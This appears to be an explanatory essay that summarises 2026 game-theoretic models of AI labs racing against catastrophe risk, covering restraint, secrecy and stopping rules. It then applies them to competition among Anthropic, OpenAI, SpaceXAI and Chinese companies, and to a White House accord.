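Companies can respond to each other in two models by Drew Fudenberg, one of the authors of the 1983 paper, and Andrew Koh.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that at every moment each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction v of that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at the rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at the rate β as its rival's does.

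A joint race adds (1 − v)(α − β) to the growth of each company's profits, compared with keeping pace with safety. If the effective yearly risk of disaster is below that figure, the companies race. Above it, both would prefer to slow down, but a leader that slows alone gives up (1 − v)α in profit growth. Between the two figures, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Above (1 − v)α, restraint is still stable, but racing at full speed in all circumstances is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = ½, the two limits are risks of 0.5 and 1 a year.

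When restraint works, the leader may wait for safety research while the follower develops at full speed to catch up. Development costs nothing in this model, so the follower never gives up for lack of money.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension, each company can hide a new AI model for a fixed time before releasing it. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before the other reacts. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 a year and a constant risk of 0.9, restraint holds only if neither company can hide a model for more than about seven months. At a risk of 0.6, the limit is one month. These limits are only illustrative, because the discount rate makes the companies extremely impatient. The analysis also treats the speed of safety research as fixed, whereas a real lab could use a slowdown to speed up that research.

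*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) simplifies the choice further. Both companies advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race has to end. It lasts at least as long as a company would continue if its rival had never started, and at most as long as a company would continue if it kept believing that its rival was about to stop. In one example, companies whose profits didn't depend on their relative position would stop after 1.0 units of time, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. Competition for market share moves the lower limit to 1.9 units and the upper limit to 3.5, where the chances of disaster are 44% and 78%. With these values, the companies can stop together at the upper limit, so seeing immediately when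 a rival stops doesn't prevent a very dangerous race.

If each company takes too long to detect that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain, because whoever stops first falls behind for too long before the other follows. The same can happen if each thinks its rival is too likely never to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, since it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. These results depend on stopping being permanent. In reality, a company that stops can start again, so seeing it stop is less reassuring.

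*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to three labs that each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. When they race, the sprint from Gan's pause model takes the same 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the sprint takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower rate, its rivals slow down too, but by less. The racing speed and the 75% are inputs to the model, so it explains why labs might race that hard but doesn't predict that they will.

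### Do followers give up?

Anthropic has kept racing despite OpenAI's lead in compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's fell from 1.8 to 1.46 during 2025, and Anthropic's spending kept growing faster in 2026. Models in which any visible lead settles the race can't explain this. Models with stages and chance explain it better, because close rivals in them spend heavily, and the two labs are about four months apart. The leader also spends more, as in Harris and Vickers's models. But in those models the follower tends to fall further behind, while Anthropic has been catching up.

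SpaceXAI looks more like a discouraged follower, since it gave up Colossus 1 to Anthropic, though it kept training its own models elsewhere. In the patent models, a company that drops out only saves its money. A company with chips can also rent them to a rival, which makes dropping out more attractive and strengthens whoever is still racing.

Chinese companies have kept investing despite having perhaps a tenth of America's compute. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. Such spending makes sense if each step costs a follower less because it can copy, if coming second is still worthwhile, or if Beijing mainly wants to prevent an American monopoly. The spending figures don't show which reason matters most.

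Company leaders talk about pausing like players in a game of trust. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too. In September their companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much from racing as before. Anthropic later delayed its next training run on its own, but only by weeks.

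All of these models are hard to test, mainly because AI developers earn money during the race, whereas the loser of a patent race recovers none of its spending. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its spending on compute, so it could have good reason to buy more chips even if it expected OpenAI to reach the target first.
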